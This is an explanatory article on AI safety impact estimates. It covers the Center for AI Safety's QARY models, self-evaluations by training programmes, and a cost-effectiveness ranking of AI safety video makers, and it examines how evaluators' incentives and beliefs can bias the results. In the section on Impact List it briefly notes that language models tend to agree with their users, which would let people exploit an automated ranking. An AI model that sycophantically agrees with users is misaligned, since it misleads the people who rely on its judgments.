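# Who estimates the impact of AI safety work, and how their incentives affect the results

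## What are AI safety impact estimates, and who has made them?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. It includes technical research on AI systems, policy work, and *field-building*, which means bringing more people into the area through courses, fellowships and workshops. Donations fund much of this work, so donors and people who might spend years of their careers on it want to know what it achieves. An *impact estimate* is an attempt to quantify how much good a programme, grant or organization does, often per dollar.

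Donors to global health charities have had public estimates of this kind for years, chiefly from GiveWell, an American evaluator that recommends charities based on trials and cost data. AI safety has only a handful, and most come from people with some tie to the work they are estimating. An organization may evaluate its own programme (a *self-evaluation*) or pay an outsider to do it (a *commissioned evaluation*). Other estimates come from people who raise money for the field or are thinking of joining it. Such ties are a reason to check an estimate, but they don't show that it is wrong.

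### What goes into an estimate

A hypothetical course costs $300,000 and has 30 students, 12 of whom work in AI safety a year later. Anyone with the accounts and a list of alumni can count the cost and the outcome. But some of the 12 would have entered the field anyway, so the organizers can only claim the *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. They estimate this at a third of the placements, or four people, and assume that each will do five years of research. They give each year a weight of one half because a beginner's year is worth less than a veteran's. The result is 4 × 5 × 0.5 = 10 *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs), which are years of research weighted by the researcher's type and ability and by the topic's relevance to safety. The course therefore produces about 33 QARYs per million dollars.

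Each input is a *parameter*, and the organizers could defend quite different values. If half of the 12 alumni owe their entry to the course, stay for eight years and count 0.8 each, the total is 38.4 QARYs, or 128 per million dollars. A sceptic who credits the course with two people, for three years, at 0.3 each, gets 1.8 QARYs, or 6 per million. These estimates differ by a factor of 21, although both use the same cost and the same 12 alumni.

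Converting research years into lives requires further weights, which can affect the result far more than all the earlier steps. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in micro-dooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive are counted, one micro-doom is worth about 8,000 expected lives. A commenter on the post assumed instead that 10³⁶ people could one day inhabit the galaxy, and got 10³⁰ expected lives.

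### Which inputs anyone can check

In global health, funders can eventually check their estimates against results. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell compared what it had expected of past grants with what followed. It had expected a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to bring children for vaccination, to avert about 4,000 deaths. It now thinks the grant averted about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as GiveWell had assumed. Another grant funded chlorine dispensers at village water points, but only about a third as many people used them as expected. Evidence Action, the charity running the dispensers, had reported higher use from its own monitoring. GiveWell discovered the gap through a separate study it had funded in some of the same areas. It then paid an outside group to repeat the charity's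 procedure in the same places, and traced most of the discrepancy to the charity's staff not following the written protocol, for instance in choosing which households to visit.

These checks are limited because GiveWell has no new trial of the vaccination programme and still infers the 8,000 deaths from older evidence. But cost and use were measured.

Much less of an AI safety estimate can be checked against results in this way. Costs and head counts can be, and the counterfactual share could be, at least roughly, if programmes followed up the applicants they had narrowly turned away. However, Thomas-Walters (2026) reviewed 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found none that had published a comparison with such applicants. Nobody has a way to measure the value of a year of research. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) assumed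 that the risk falls by 5% each time cumulative research doubles, a figure suggested in a forum comment. Hazem says this assumption largely determines whether the whole field of about 1,100 people lowers the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points.

It isn't settled whether the impact of AI safety work is positive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, replied to Hazem that getting the sign right is the whole difficulty, since work that exaggerates progress encourages false hope. Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models himself, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialize. None of the estimates described below could prove either of them wrong.

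### Incentive, belief and selection

People naturally suspect a motive when an organization publishes a flattering number about itself. A *conflict of interest* is a tie of money, friendship, career or reputation between an evaluator and what is evaluated. The organizer of the invented course has one if next year's salary depends on the next grant. If the organizer is unsure whether to credit the course with a third or half of its placements, they may settle on half. This is an example of *motivated parameter choice*, which means choosing values for uncertain inputs that suit the author, knowingly or not.

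But the organizer may also pick half out of sincere belief. People who think AI could kill everyone are the most likely to work on preventing it, and they would give high numbers even if they were anonymous and unpaid. High valuations also come from outside the field. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) reports in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that the Stanford economist Charles Jones used standard cost-benefit analysis and concluded that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety. Jones was estimating what a country should spend, not what any programme achieves, but his result shows that people can arrive at a large figure without having a fellowship to defend.

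Hazem's estimate shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a number. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship, and concluded that an early-career safety researcher does as much good as about $5 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. Hazem used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and credited the figure to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member of the group pointed out that its published figure was 25%. The mistake made a key input about 33 times too small, which weakened Hazem's case for safety work. But a low input also helped Hazem show unconvinced friends that the case holds even on sceptical assumptions. Hazem said the error came from using an AI model to search for sources and not checking the number, which is probably the full explanation.

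Published estimates can be too high on average even if no author is biased. Suppose ten equally effective courses each make an honest estimate, and chance errors make five estimates too high and five too low. If the five courses with low estimates don't publish them, the published average will be too high. This is *publication selection*, in which an estimate's result affects whether it is published. Estimates can also go unpublished for reasons other than their results. A representative of ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, commented under Thomas-Walters's audit that the organization had used an impact assessment in a funding application and released it only after the audit came out.

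These sources of bias need different remedies. Having an independent evaluator make the estimate addresses the organizer's incentive. But if the evaluator comes from the same community as the organizer, their shared beliefs will still affect the estimate. Changing who makes the estimates also doesn't address the problem of estimates that go unpublished.

### The public estimates

*Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski's proposal on the charity crowdfunding site Manifund, provides a starting list of four estimates. He found them by searching LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people in the field publish and argue. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation.

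The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, modelled its own field-building in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and in a companion post on programmes for professionals. MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, assessed itself, largely using ratings from its fellows. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, evaluated AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, at the request of its organizers. They disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp with friends in its community, and that the organizers could comment on a draft. Holton later converted the result into quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) to compare it with the Center for AI Safety's figures, which required the further assumption that each new researcher does ten years of work.

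The fourth was Nuño Sempere's, the only one that did not come from the organization being judged or a contractor it had hired. In 2021 Sempere tried to find out whether numerical evaluation could work for longtermist organizations, which aim to improve the very long-run future. He reported that he had not reached figures that would let a donor compare and rank them. One organization he looked at, ALLFED, plans how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. It had published a model giving about 95% confidence that an extra dollar to its cause did more good than an extra dollar on AI risk. Sempere put his own parameters into the same model and got about 50%. For a programme of $100 million, the figure fell from ALLFED's 60% to 15%, though he thought 15% was probably too low.

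This single case can't separate the effect of ALLFED's incentives from that of its sincere belief in its own work, but it does show how much estimates can differ when different people use the same model structure. Sempere wasn't neutral either. He sorted one institute's researchers into those he considered aligned with longtermist aims and those he didn't, which commenters called almost unfairly subjective. For 80,000 Hours, a careers service, he said he was deferring a good deal to the organization's evaluation of itself, so an outside estimate can depend partly on an inside one.

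Later estimates cover research careers, training programmes and video makers. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (Taylor, 2022) estimated the value of a research career before Hazem did. A commenter objected that Taylor had divided the whole field's impact by the number of people in it, which gives the average researcher's impact, when a newcomer adds less than the average. Training programmes have continued to assess themselves. In 2026, MATS analysed 123 alumni survey responses and treated the results as an upper bound, since successful alumni are more likely to answer. Austin Chen, of Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch ranked people who make videos about AI safety using the *quality-adjusted viewer minute* (QAVM), a minute of viewing weighted for the audience, the fidelity of the message and agreement with it.

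*Introducing Impact List* (Olds, 2026) has the widest scope. It presents a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the expected good of their donations. Language models produce most of the estimates, with some manual review by Olds. On the default settings, AI risk has the lowest cost per life saved of 28 causes, at $137. Olds expects that a popular site with that result would send more money to AI safety, and Olds's profile describes work on several projects to reduce AI risk. Olds acknowledges that users can't see the prompts behind the numbers and that the process relies on the judgment of one person without a reputation as a researcher. When a commenter argued that ALLFED deserved a figure close to the one for AI risk, Olds gave the question to two language models and published the transcripts. Olds added that a fully automatic version would be easy to exploit because the models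 tend to agree with their users.

| Author | Payer | Subject | Unit | Tie to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, including *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* | Center for AI Safety | Its student and professional programmes | QARYs | Judges its own work |
| Holton and Yagudin | AI Safety Camp | AI Safety Camp | Cost per new researcher | Hired by the subject; Arb's directors are alumni |
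| Nuño Sempere, 2021 | None known | Longtermist organizations | No common unit | Same community |
| MATS, on winter 2023–24 | MATS | Its fellowship | Mostly fellows' ratings | Judges its own work |
| MATS, 2026 | MATS | Its alumni | Share reaching each outcome | Judges its own work |
| ML4Good, 2026 | ML4Good | Its courses | Cost per outcome | Judges its own work |
| Taylor, 2022 | None known | A research career | Effect per researcher | None known |
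| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | None known | A research career | Micro-dooms per researcher | None known |
| Hazem, 2026 | None known | An early research career | Equivalent donations to GiveWell's charities | Was weighing that career |
| Abramovitch and Chen | Manifund | Makers of AI safety videos | QAVMs per dollar | Manifund raises money for AI safety projects |
| Olds, 2026 | None; has not accepted offers of grants | 73 philanthropists, 28 causes | Dollars per life | Works on reducing AI risk |

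The organization being evaluated made or paid for five of the eleven estimates in the table. None of the eleven came from a professional evaluator from another field, or from anyone who started out doubting that AI safety work is worth much. Thomas-Walters comes closest, as an evaluation specialist new to AI safety with no stake in the programmes, but the audit examined other people's evidence and produced no estimate. The group of people involved is also small. Olds thanks both Chen and Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, for feedback on Impact List, and the same two people were the main respondents to Kniejski's project.

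### The review that Kniejski did not do

Kniejski wanted to do for AI safety what Animal Charity Evaluators does for animal charities. He asked for between $500 and $3,000, depending on how thorough donors wanted him to be. He would collect papers from organizations' websites and grants from funders' databases, ask programmes how many people they had trained, and compare organizations that work in similar ways. He would use citations as a proxy for the value of research.

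Kidd, who also makes grants through Manifund, offered part of the money. Kidd wrote that public impact analysis of AI safety organizations was very rare and that there should be more of it. Kidd also disclosed several conflicts of interest: a position at MATS, a board seat at another organization, advisory roles at several more, and a reputation as a grantmaker that depends on AI safety projects turning out well. As a safeguard, Kidd asked Kniejski to put the key results in a public database, where others could spot discrepancies, and to name Kidd as a possible conflict of interest in anything he published.

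Kidd's offer can be read in two ways. He heads one of the organizations most likely to be reviewed, so a review he helps fund is close to a commissioned evaluation, whichever budget the money comes from. But he could have stayed quiet, which suggests he wasn't trying to avoid scrutiny. The reviewer also had ties to the field. Kniejski's profile lists taking part in AI Safety Camp, contributing to the model tests of the nonprofit METR, and joining research hackathons run by Apart, another AI safety organization.

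Chen made a small donation but worried that Kniejski might not appreciate the size of the task, which seemed to call for technical expertise, grantmaking experience or inside knowledge. He also noted that researchers don't usually judge their fields by cost-effectiveness. Chen suggested working through one example in public before collecting all the data. He later named Manifund when asked which organization he would most like to see analysed.

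About two months after the offers, Kniejski dropped the request, and Manifund returned the donors' money. He explained that he wasn't short of funds. After reading the literature and the organizations' accounts of how their work was meant to help, he had concluded that "no one knows what to do when it comes to technical research." He thought governance and field-building might be different. The difficulty of the job was enough to make him stop, and nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone pressured him.

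### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

Practitioners mostly give the same explanation. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked the EA Forum for figures such as "$10 million to this organization cuts extinction risk by so much". Dickens replied that nobody could produce them with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough version was possible, but its author would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would greatly alter the result. Dickens also mentioned that he was available for commissions of this sort, so he had an incentive to say the job could be done well, which gives his answer some weight.

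Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy (the large funder now called Coefficient Giving) and had earlier worked at GiveWell, stressed that impact estimates in AI safety quickly become outdated. One study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication. In AI safety, a research approach can come into fashion and go out again within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. Zabel also thought that few small and mid-sized donors would change their giving in response to the estimates, which makes them less worth producing. Chen added that results take a long time to appear, and compared the field to early-stage venture investing, where there is little data to analyse.

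Manifund's *GiveWell for AI Safety* describes a brief attempt to compare AI safety organizations. The author started with more than 50 and spent about 20 hours, mostly working out which of them were trying to do comparable things. This produced a classification by strategy and a list of six nonprofits that worked on the safety of superintelligent systems and were seeking donations. The attempt stalled there because the author did not know how to rank the six, and there was no sign of pressure from the organizations. The author expected that a hundred hours of work would have led to quite different conclusions.

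Other explanations involve incentives. Chen pointed out that AI safety is a tight-knit field where people share opinions by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. He also thought the large funders had little to gain from releasing their analyses. *My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects* blames the field's culture of not caring about cost-effectiveness while money was plentiful. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its evaluation because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had no strong reason to do the same.

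Kidd nevertheless attributed the problem mostly to the difficulty of the task. Safety work is meant to lower the risk of catastrophe, but Kidd argued that nobody can observe that benefit in the near term and that the available proxies may mislead. A good evaluator would therefore need real expertise in AI safety strategy, and the field's grantmakers already struggle to hire people who have it. Kidd would fund a GiveWell for AI safety, according to the comment, if doing so were not an obvious conflict of interest. A commenter with a global health background disagreed about which expertise was needed, arguing that evaluating impact is a separate skill and that few people in AI safety have trained in it.

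The difficulty is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some of the work already exists. A commenter on Trazzi's question said that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates in choosing what to recommend. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and published none of them. If funders find such numbers good enough to help guide their grants, the numbers can't be worthless. Difficulty does explain why there is no ranking that people with different views of AI risk would all accept. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed instead publishing conditional estimates of how much a particular use of an extra million dollars would achieve under a stated set of assumptions.

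Nobody in the discussion took up Nanda's suggestion. When a reader asked in April 2026 whether Manifund had published anything of the kind, Chen pointed to the ranking of video makers and said that nothing else was planned.

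## How much can an organization's own assumptions raise its estimate?

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness models it had commissioned to help it choose between field-building programmes. The models included some of other organizations' programmes, but the three with the highest scores were the Center's own. All three took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* explains their scores.

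A social costing $5,200 scored 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, a $110,000 workshop scored 3,300, and a $65,000 prize competition scored 390. For comparison, paying a talented scientist $500,000 for a year of safety research scored an estimated 170 per million. On these figures, a dollar spent on the social did roughly 170 times as much good as a dollar spent on the scientist. The inputs came from the Center's staff and a survey of practitioners, so some of that lead may come from the Center's own views.

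### From participants to research years

One QARY is a full year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works at peak productivity, does the research now, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool AI systems. All other research gets a weight relative to this standard. For each participant, the authors multiply the weights and add up the result over 60 years:

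QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the rate at which the Center would trade an hour of one kind of researcher's work for an hour of a scientist's. A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. Relevance is a similar weighting for research topics. Adversarial robustness has a weight of 1, trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model and activated by a trigger) have 10, and "power aversion" has 100. Topics that the Center thinks have little to do with safety get 0. A programme's benefit is its counterfactual impact in QARYs.

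The paper starts with a simple example of a programme with 100 researchers and a budget of $100,000. Without the programme, everyone spends 60 years on topics with a relevance of 0. With it, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead, and all the other weights are 1. Each participant then adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, which makes 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars. Even this modest invented programme beats the talented scientist, because the 1% change lasts 60 years.

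### Why the social scored so high

The authors then replaced the simple assumptions with more realistic ones in stages. The scores, in QARYs per million dollars, changed as follows:

| After adding | Social | Workshop | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs and numbers of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Weights for type of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Ability and relevance of topics | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
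| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

Cost per participant matters most. It was about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. The social cost so little per participant partly because its guests were already at the conference, and partly because anyone who stayed for more than five minutes counted as a participant.

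The weights for type of researcher more than doubled the scores of the social and the workshop, which attracted many professors. The same weights cut the prize's score by more than half, because many of its entrants were engineers.

The third stage depends on how much a programme changes what people work on afterwards. The estimate for the prize rests on an assumption that 2% of the later research by scientists, professors and PhD students would move towards trojans, raising its average relevance from 5.05 to 5.15. For the social, a commenter who ran the published code found that average relevance rose from 0.206 to 0.2574. The change is small on a scale that goes up to 100, but it is a 25% increase, and the commenter was surprised that a social could cause it.

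Finally, the authors valued each year of research 20% less than the same research a year earlier. They argued that young research areas tend to grow exponentially, so people who enter early have more influence over their direction. At this rate, 60 years of research are worth about 4.5 years of research today, which accounts for nearly all of the roughly fourteenfold fall in the last row. In Holton's comparison of AI Safety Camp with these models, the camp's figure fell from 333 to about 75 QARYs per million after Holton adopted the 20% rate and counted only half of the new researchers as scientists.

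The social's benefit is roughly the product of three numbers. The commenter's run of the code gave about 310 attendees, who count as 680 scientists after weighting. Multiplying 680 by the rise in relevance (0.0514) and by 4.5 years gives 157 QARYs, close to the published 150. The scientist's benefit rests on two assumptions, ten times average ability and a topic with a relevance of 10, which together give 100 QARYs for one year. Small adjustments for discounting and productivity reduce this to 84. The social's estimated benefit is therefore nearly twice the scientist's, at about a hundredth of the cost.

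### How small could the shift be?

The authors estimated the rise in relevance rather than measuring it. They asked people with direct experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, multiplied the answers by the Center's relevance weights, and adjusted the results for consistency. They wrote in a footnote that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important parameter.

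But even if the assumed shift were far too large, the social would still be more cost-effective than the scientist. To match the scientist's 170 QARYs per million dollars, a $5,200 event needs to produce only 0.88 QARYs, and the model's estimate is 150. The benefit is proportional to the shift, so the two would be equal only if the shift were about 170 times smaller, or 0.0003 instead of 0.0514.

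The original assumption is equivalent to 1.6 of the 310 attendees switching permanently from an irrelevant topic to trojans. The break-even assumption is equivalent to a 1% chance that one attendee switches, which even someone who doubts that socials change many careers could accept.

The prize has much less room for error, since its lead over the scientist disappears if its benefit is 56% lower than the authors thought. The ranking of the social above the workshop is also fairly fragile. When a reader asked where the numbers for changed careers came from, the authors replied that the ranking did not depend heavily on them, because the assumed effects of the programmes differed only by a factor of about two. The reader correctly answered that this similarity was itself an assumption. The workshop would draw level with the social if its effect per person were nine times as large as the authors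 assumed. That is plausible, because people at the workshop sat through at least one full presentation, while people at the social may have stayed for six minutes.

The social's lead also depends on assumptions other than the size of the shift. In the published estimate, the scientist's benefit stops when the funding does, while the social's guests keep their slightly changed interests for the rest of their careers. The scientist also works on trojans, although the Center considers power aversion ten times as relevant. The next table shows roughly how changing these choices would affect the published figures.

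| Assumption | Social | Scientist | Social's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 29,000 | 170 | 170 times |
| The shift is half as large | 14,500 | 170 | 85 times |
| Every attendee counts as one scientist | 13,000 | 170 | 78 times |
| The shift lasts one year | 5,800 | 170 | 34 times |
| The scientist stays on trojans permanently | 29,000 | 840 | 35 times |
| The scientist works on power aversion | 29,000 | 1,700 | 17 times |

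No single change removes the social's lead. However, the social scores about 1,300 and the scientist 1,700 if the shift is half as large and lasts only a year, every attendee counts as one scientist, and the scientist works on power aversion. A sceptic could reasonably hold all four views.

Even a large lead wouldn't mean a donor should put a million dollars into socials, because that would pay for about 190 of them and there aren't 190 conferences like NeurIPS. The authors similarly said that socials scale less well than workshops and prizes.

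### How motivated parameter choice could work here

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a small bias in each can produce a large error. The social's score depends on at least six uncertain inputs: the number of attendees, their weights, the size of the shift, how long it lasts, the discount rate and the cost. If an author made each of these 25% too favourable, the result would be nearly four times too high, and at 50% it would be 11 times too high. For such errors alone to produce a 170-fold lead, each input would have to be off by a factor of about 2.4. People in the field disagree about some of these inputs by much more than that.

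Such a tilt can come from checking low results harder than high ones. Suppose the first version of a model gives a programme a score of 3, and the programme's organizers are sure it is better than that. They will probably go back over the inputs and find one that looks too low. If the score is 300, they may not look as hard. This could have happened with the Center's models, because the authors adjusted values ad hoc when staff and practitioners disagreed about a parameter. But there is no evidence that these adjustments favoured the Center.

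The relevance weights leave the most room for an author's views. The authors acknowledged that two plausible sets of weights could give results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. They also modelled a hypothetical prize for work on power aversion, which differed from the real prize for work on trojans only in its topic and in having $15,000 less in awards. The hypothetical prize scored 9,900, compared with 390 for the real one, mostly because the Center gives power aversion ten times the weight of trojans.

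The Center for AI Safety also does its own research, some of it on topics that it weights heavily. *AISN #28*, a newsletter reviewing the Center's work in 2023, described that year's trojan competition as building on the Center's research expertise. An organization that rates its own topics highly will tend to rate programmes that promote those topics highly too, whether or not the ratings are correct.

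### Evidence against a self-serving reading

The Center could easily have given its own work more flattering estimates. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the Center's own summer course for undergraduates a score of only 19, about a ninth of the scientist's figure. The course cost $330,000 and produced an estimated 6.4 QARYs, mainly because the Center thought it did little to change what students later worked on. The low score is good evidence of candour, but it would be better evidence if the Center had still been running the course. The Center had already replaced it with one it expected to be more cost-effective, so the score didn't threaten anything it wanted to fund.

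The authors also seem to have been generous to at least one outside programme. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students, scored 4.7. Its organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so they took no part in the argument over their weights, unlike the video makers whom Abramovitch and Chen later ranked. To compensate, the authors leaned towards optimism when they were very uncertain about programmes that the Center didn't run.

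The comparison with the scientist is stricter than necessary because it gives the scientist ten times the average ability, while everyone at the social is average. If the scientist were average too, the baseline would fall to 17 and the social's lead would grow to 1,700 times. The discount rate also counts against the Center's events, since their benefits are spread over decades and the scientist's come within a year. Before the final stage, which includes the discount, the social led by nearly 2,000 times. The authors also considered a 30% rate plausible, which would cut the final lead by about another third.

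The same discount does favour the Center's conference events over programmes for students, who won't do research for years. The final stage divided the student programmes' scores by between 20 and 70, and the conference events' scores by about 14. But the Center ran both kinds of programme, so it is hard to say which discount rate would have favoured the Center.

The authors reported one finding that was unflattering to the workshop. They estimated that the Center could cut $75,000 of award money from its $110,000 budget and keep about 70% of the benefit. An organization trying to protect its budget would have had a reason to omit this estimate.

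Readers could also check the work, because the Center for AI Safety published the code and a spreadsheet, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, which defines the inputs and lists their values. The commenter who ran the code got 29,000 for the social, 3,200 for the workshop and 320 for the prize, roughly reproducing the published results.

The same commenter noticed that the code seemed to divide the social's total effect among 400 attendees, while the model generated only about 310. If this was an error, it went against the Center's interest, since correcting it would raise the social's score by more than a quarter. Another reader couldn't find the scientist's tenfold ability in the parameter files. Outsiders could raise these questions only because the files were public.

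The authors described most of their inputs as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and said that the models should support decisions, not determine them. Caveats like these don't correct a biased number, but they make it less likely that the authors were trying to pass off a guess as a measurement.

### Could anyone tell motive from belief?

Staff would publish the same figures whether they sincerely think power aversion is a hundred times as relevant as adversarial robustness or had talked themselves into that weight because it justified their events, so readers can't tell which is true from the score of 29,000.

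The Center's later actions don't help much either. It helped host the trojan competition again at NeurIPS 2023, although the prize had scored lowest of the three. More than 125 teams took part. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45*, it was still organizing conference workshops and socials in 2024. People would have continued these events whether they sincerely believed in them or merely liked running them.

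A record of how the inputs changed would be more informative. If the Center released the practitioners' original answers, readers could check whether the later adjustments tended to raise the scores of its own programmes more than those of others. Staff could also weight research topics before knowing which programmes the weights would affect.

Another test would be to have people who share the Center's views about AI risk, but have no connection to its programmes, choose the weights. If they chose similar weights, belief would be enough to explain the Center's choices. If their weights were consistently less favourable to the Center, its interests would be a more likely explanation. Researchers in some other fields have measured such differences between analysts.

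The paper itself proposes comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. This would test whether the assumed shift is accurate, which matters more to a donor than why someone chose it. If the Center's guesses about its own programmes repeatedly turned out too high while its guesses about other people's didn't, that would also be evidence that its interests had influenced its assumptions.

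For a social, though, the assumed effect is too small to detect. The model implies that about 1.6 extra people out of 310 would move into trojan research. If 5% of similar researchers moved into safety work anyway, about 15 of the 310 would do so, and chance alone would often change that count by four or more. To detect the difference reliably, a study would need roughly 30,000 people in each group, about as many as would attend a hundred socials. The break-even effect is 170 times smaller than the assumed one, so no realistic study could show that the social was worse value than the scientist unless the social did noticeable harm.

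Longer programmes are easier to test because they are supposed to affect each participant much more. Thomas-Walters argued in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that evaluators could study past cohorts cheaply and without slowing the programmes down. If a fellowship claims to redirect a third of its participants, a few hundred records might be enough to test that claim.

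## What happened when AI safety video makers were ranked and could reply?

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, ranked about ten channels that make videos or podcasts on AI risk. Abramovitch and Chen were scoring other people's work, whereas the Center for AI Safety chose the weights for its own programmes. The creators could reply in public, and several gave their own numbers for the same formula, so readers can see where the two sides differ.

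### The formula and its weights

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes that people spent watching, and the other three are weights. Qa, the value of the audience, is 1 for a random person in the world, and Abramovitch suggested it might be a billion for an audience of only the US president. Qf, the fidelity of the message, compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If two minutes of another channel are worth one minute of Miles, that channel's Qf is 0.5. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the rater wants people to hear.

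Abramovitch then divided by cost. He counted unpaid work at the creator's normal rate and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors. He put the costs of Cognitive Revolution, a podcast near the top of the ranking, at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so subtracting the revenue tripled its score.

Abramovitch set the weights mostly by watching the videos and discussing them with Chen. He also asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him, so Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers and had the most views, got 4. Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 people at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a social called Taco Tuesday. He acknowledged that this skewed the sample towards people close to AI safety. Their answers are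 probably better evidence of who influenced that group years ago than of how much a new viewer is worth today.

Abramovitch and Chen reported that good channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, while a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about 8 minutes of viewing. This comparison favors the channels because their figure includes quality weights, including an audience weight of at least 2 for every channel, and the advertising figure doesn't. But the advertising figure also leaves out the cost of making the video, which favors advertising. Chen said they were more confident in the order of the channels than in what one QAVM is worth.

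### Trazzi's reply

Michaël Trazzi posts short clips about AI on TikTok. His channel scored 18 per dollar in the ranking, but when he put in his own data, he got 389. Trazzi called both figures quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM), but they appear to be plain viewer minutes, which is how he described the 18 in a later comment.

The score of 389 combines two changes. Trazzi cut Abramovitch's cost estimate from $24,000 to $8,000 because he had worked for only four weeks on his grant, at $2,000 a week. That triples the score. The remaining factor of about 7 comes from viewing time. Abramovitch's figure was 18 minutes per dollar, and Michael Dickens, working from the same spreadsheet, calculated 217 views per dollar. Together these imply about five seconds per view. Six of Trazzi's ten best-performing clips were more than a minute long.

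Abramovitch rejected the lower cost. Trazzi had been posting for about 13 weeks, since mid-June, and Abramovitch thought the cost should be $26,000 if anything. He said he had counted everyone's unpaid time because otherwise creators could improve their scores for a while by not paying themselves. This is a good argument, since the free weeks helped build the audience that watched during the paid ones. Trazzi then told him to use $26,000 and gave a total of 4.15 million minutes for the whole period. That works out to 160 minutes per dollar, about nine times the published score and less than half the figure in Trazzi's first correction.

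They also disagreed about how the mistake had happened. Abramovitch denied making data errors. He had asked for viewer minutes, received a number of views, and estimated the rest. Trazzi said the request came on the day of publication, when he was away from his laptop, and that TikTok doesn't make watch time easy to find. He had offered to help if they delayed the post. Chen replied that he and Abramovitch were together spending about a quarter of one full-time job on the project, and preferred to publish and take corrections in public.

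Trazzi also proposed new quality weights. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's TikTok channel about 0.1 overall, and Trazzi first suggested 2.0. He argued that his viewers were older and richer than people assume of TikTok, since 88% were over 25 and more than half lived in high-income countries. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, found the fidelity score of 0.9 used in this weight implausible because most people on TikTok are scrolling idly. Trazzi agreed that the score was too high compared with Abramovitch's scores for other channels and halved it, which lowered the weight to 1.0. For his YouTube channel, The Inside View, he proposed raising the weight from 0.2 to 2.7. That increase had some outside support, as Nanda had already called the 0.2 unreasonable.

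How good the channel looks to a donor depends on the weight given to TikTok viewing. The channel gets 160 minutes per dollar, which is 16 QAVM per dollar at Abramovitch's weight of 0.1, far below the range for good channels. At Trazzi's weight of 1.0 it is 160, which is within that range. Abramovitch defended the low weight by saying that clips from other people's podcasts convey a message poorly and that short videos attract a worse audience. Trazzi argued that his viewers engaged properly, reporting that about 11,000 people had followed him after his most viewed clip, which he estimated was 5% of those who finished it. Neither offered data on what the viewers had understood.

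### Miles's reply

Miles had missed Abramovitch's messages and responded four days after the post came out. He accepted the quality weights for the sake of argument and calculated that the ranking had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes for Miles's channel, but YouTube's own count was 46.4 million. Abramovitch also knew of about $300,000 in grants over three years, and put the channel's cost at $1 million by assuming $100,000 a year for ten years. Miles doubted that he had received that much, asked an AI research tool, and got a total of about $300,000. But Chen pointed out that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up while he funded himself, which counts as a cost under the rule Abramovitch applied to Trazzi. A commenter added that Miles had spent some of the grant money on projects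 other than videos, which would lower the cost of the videos.

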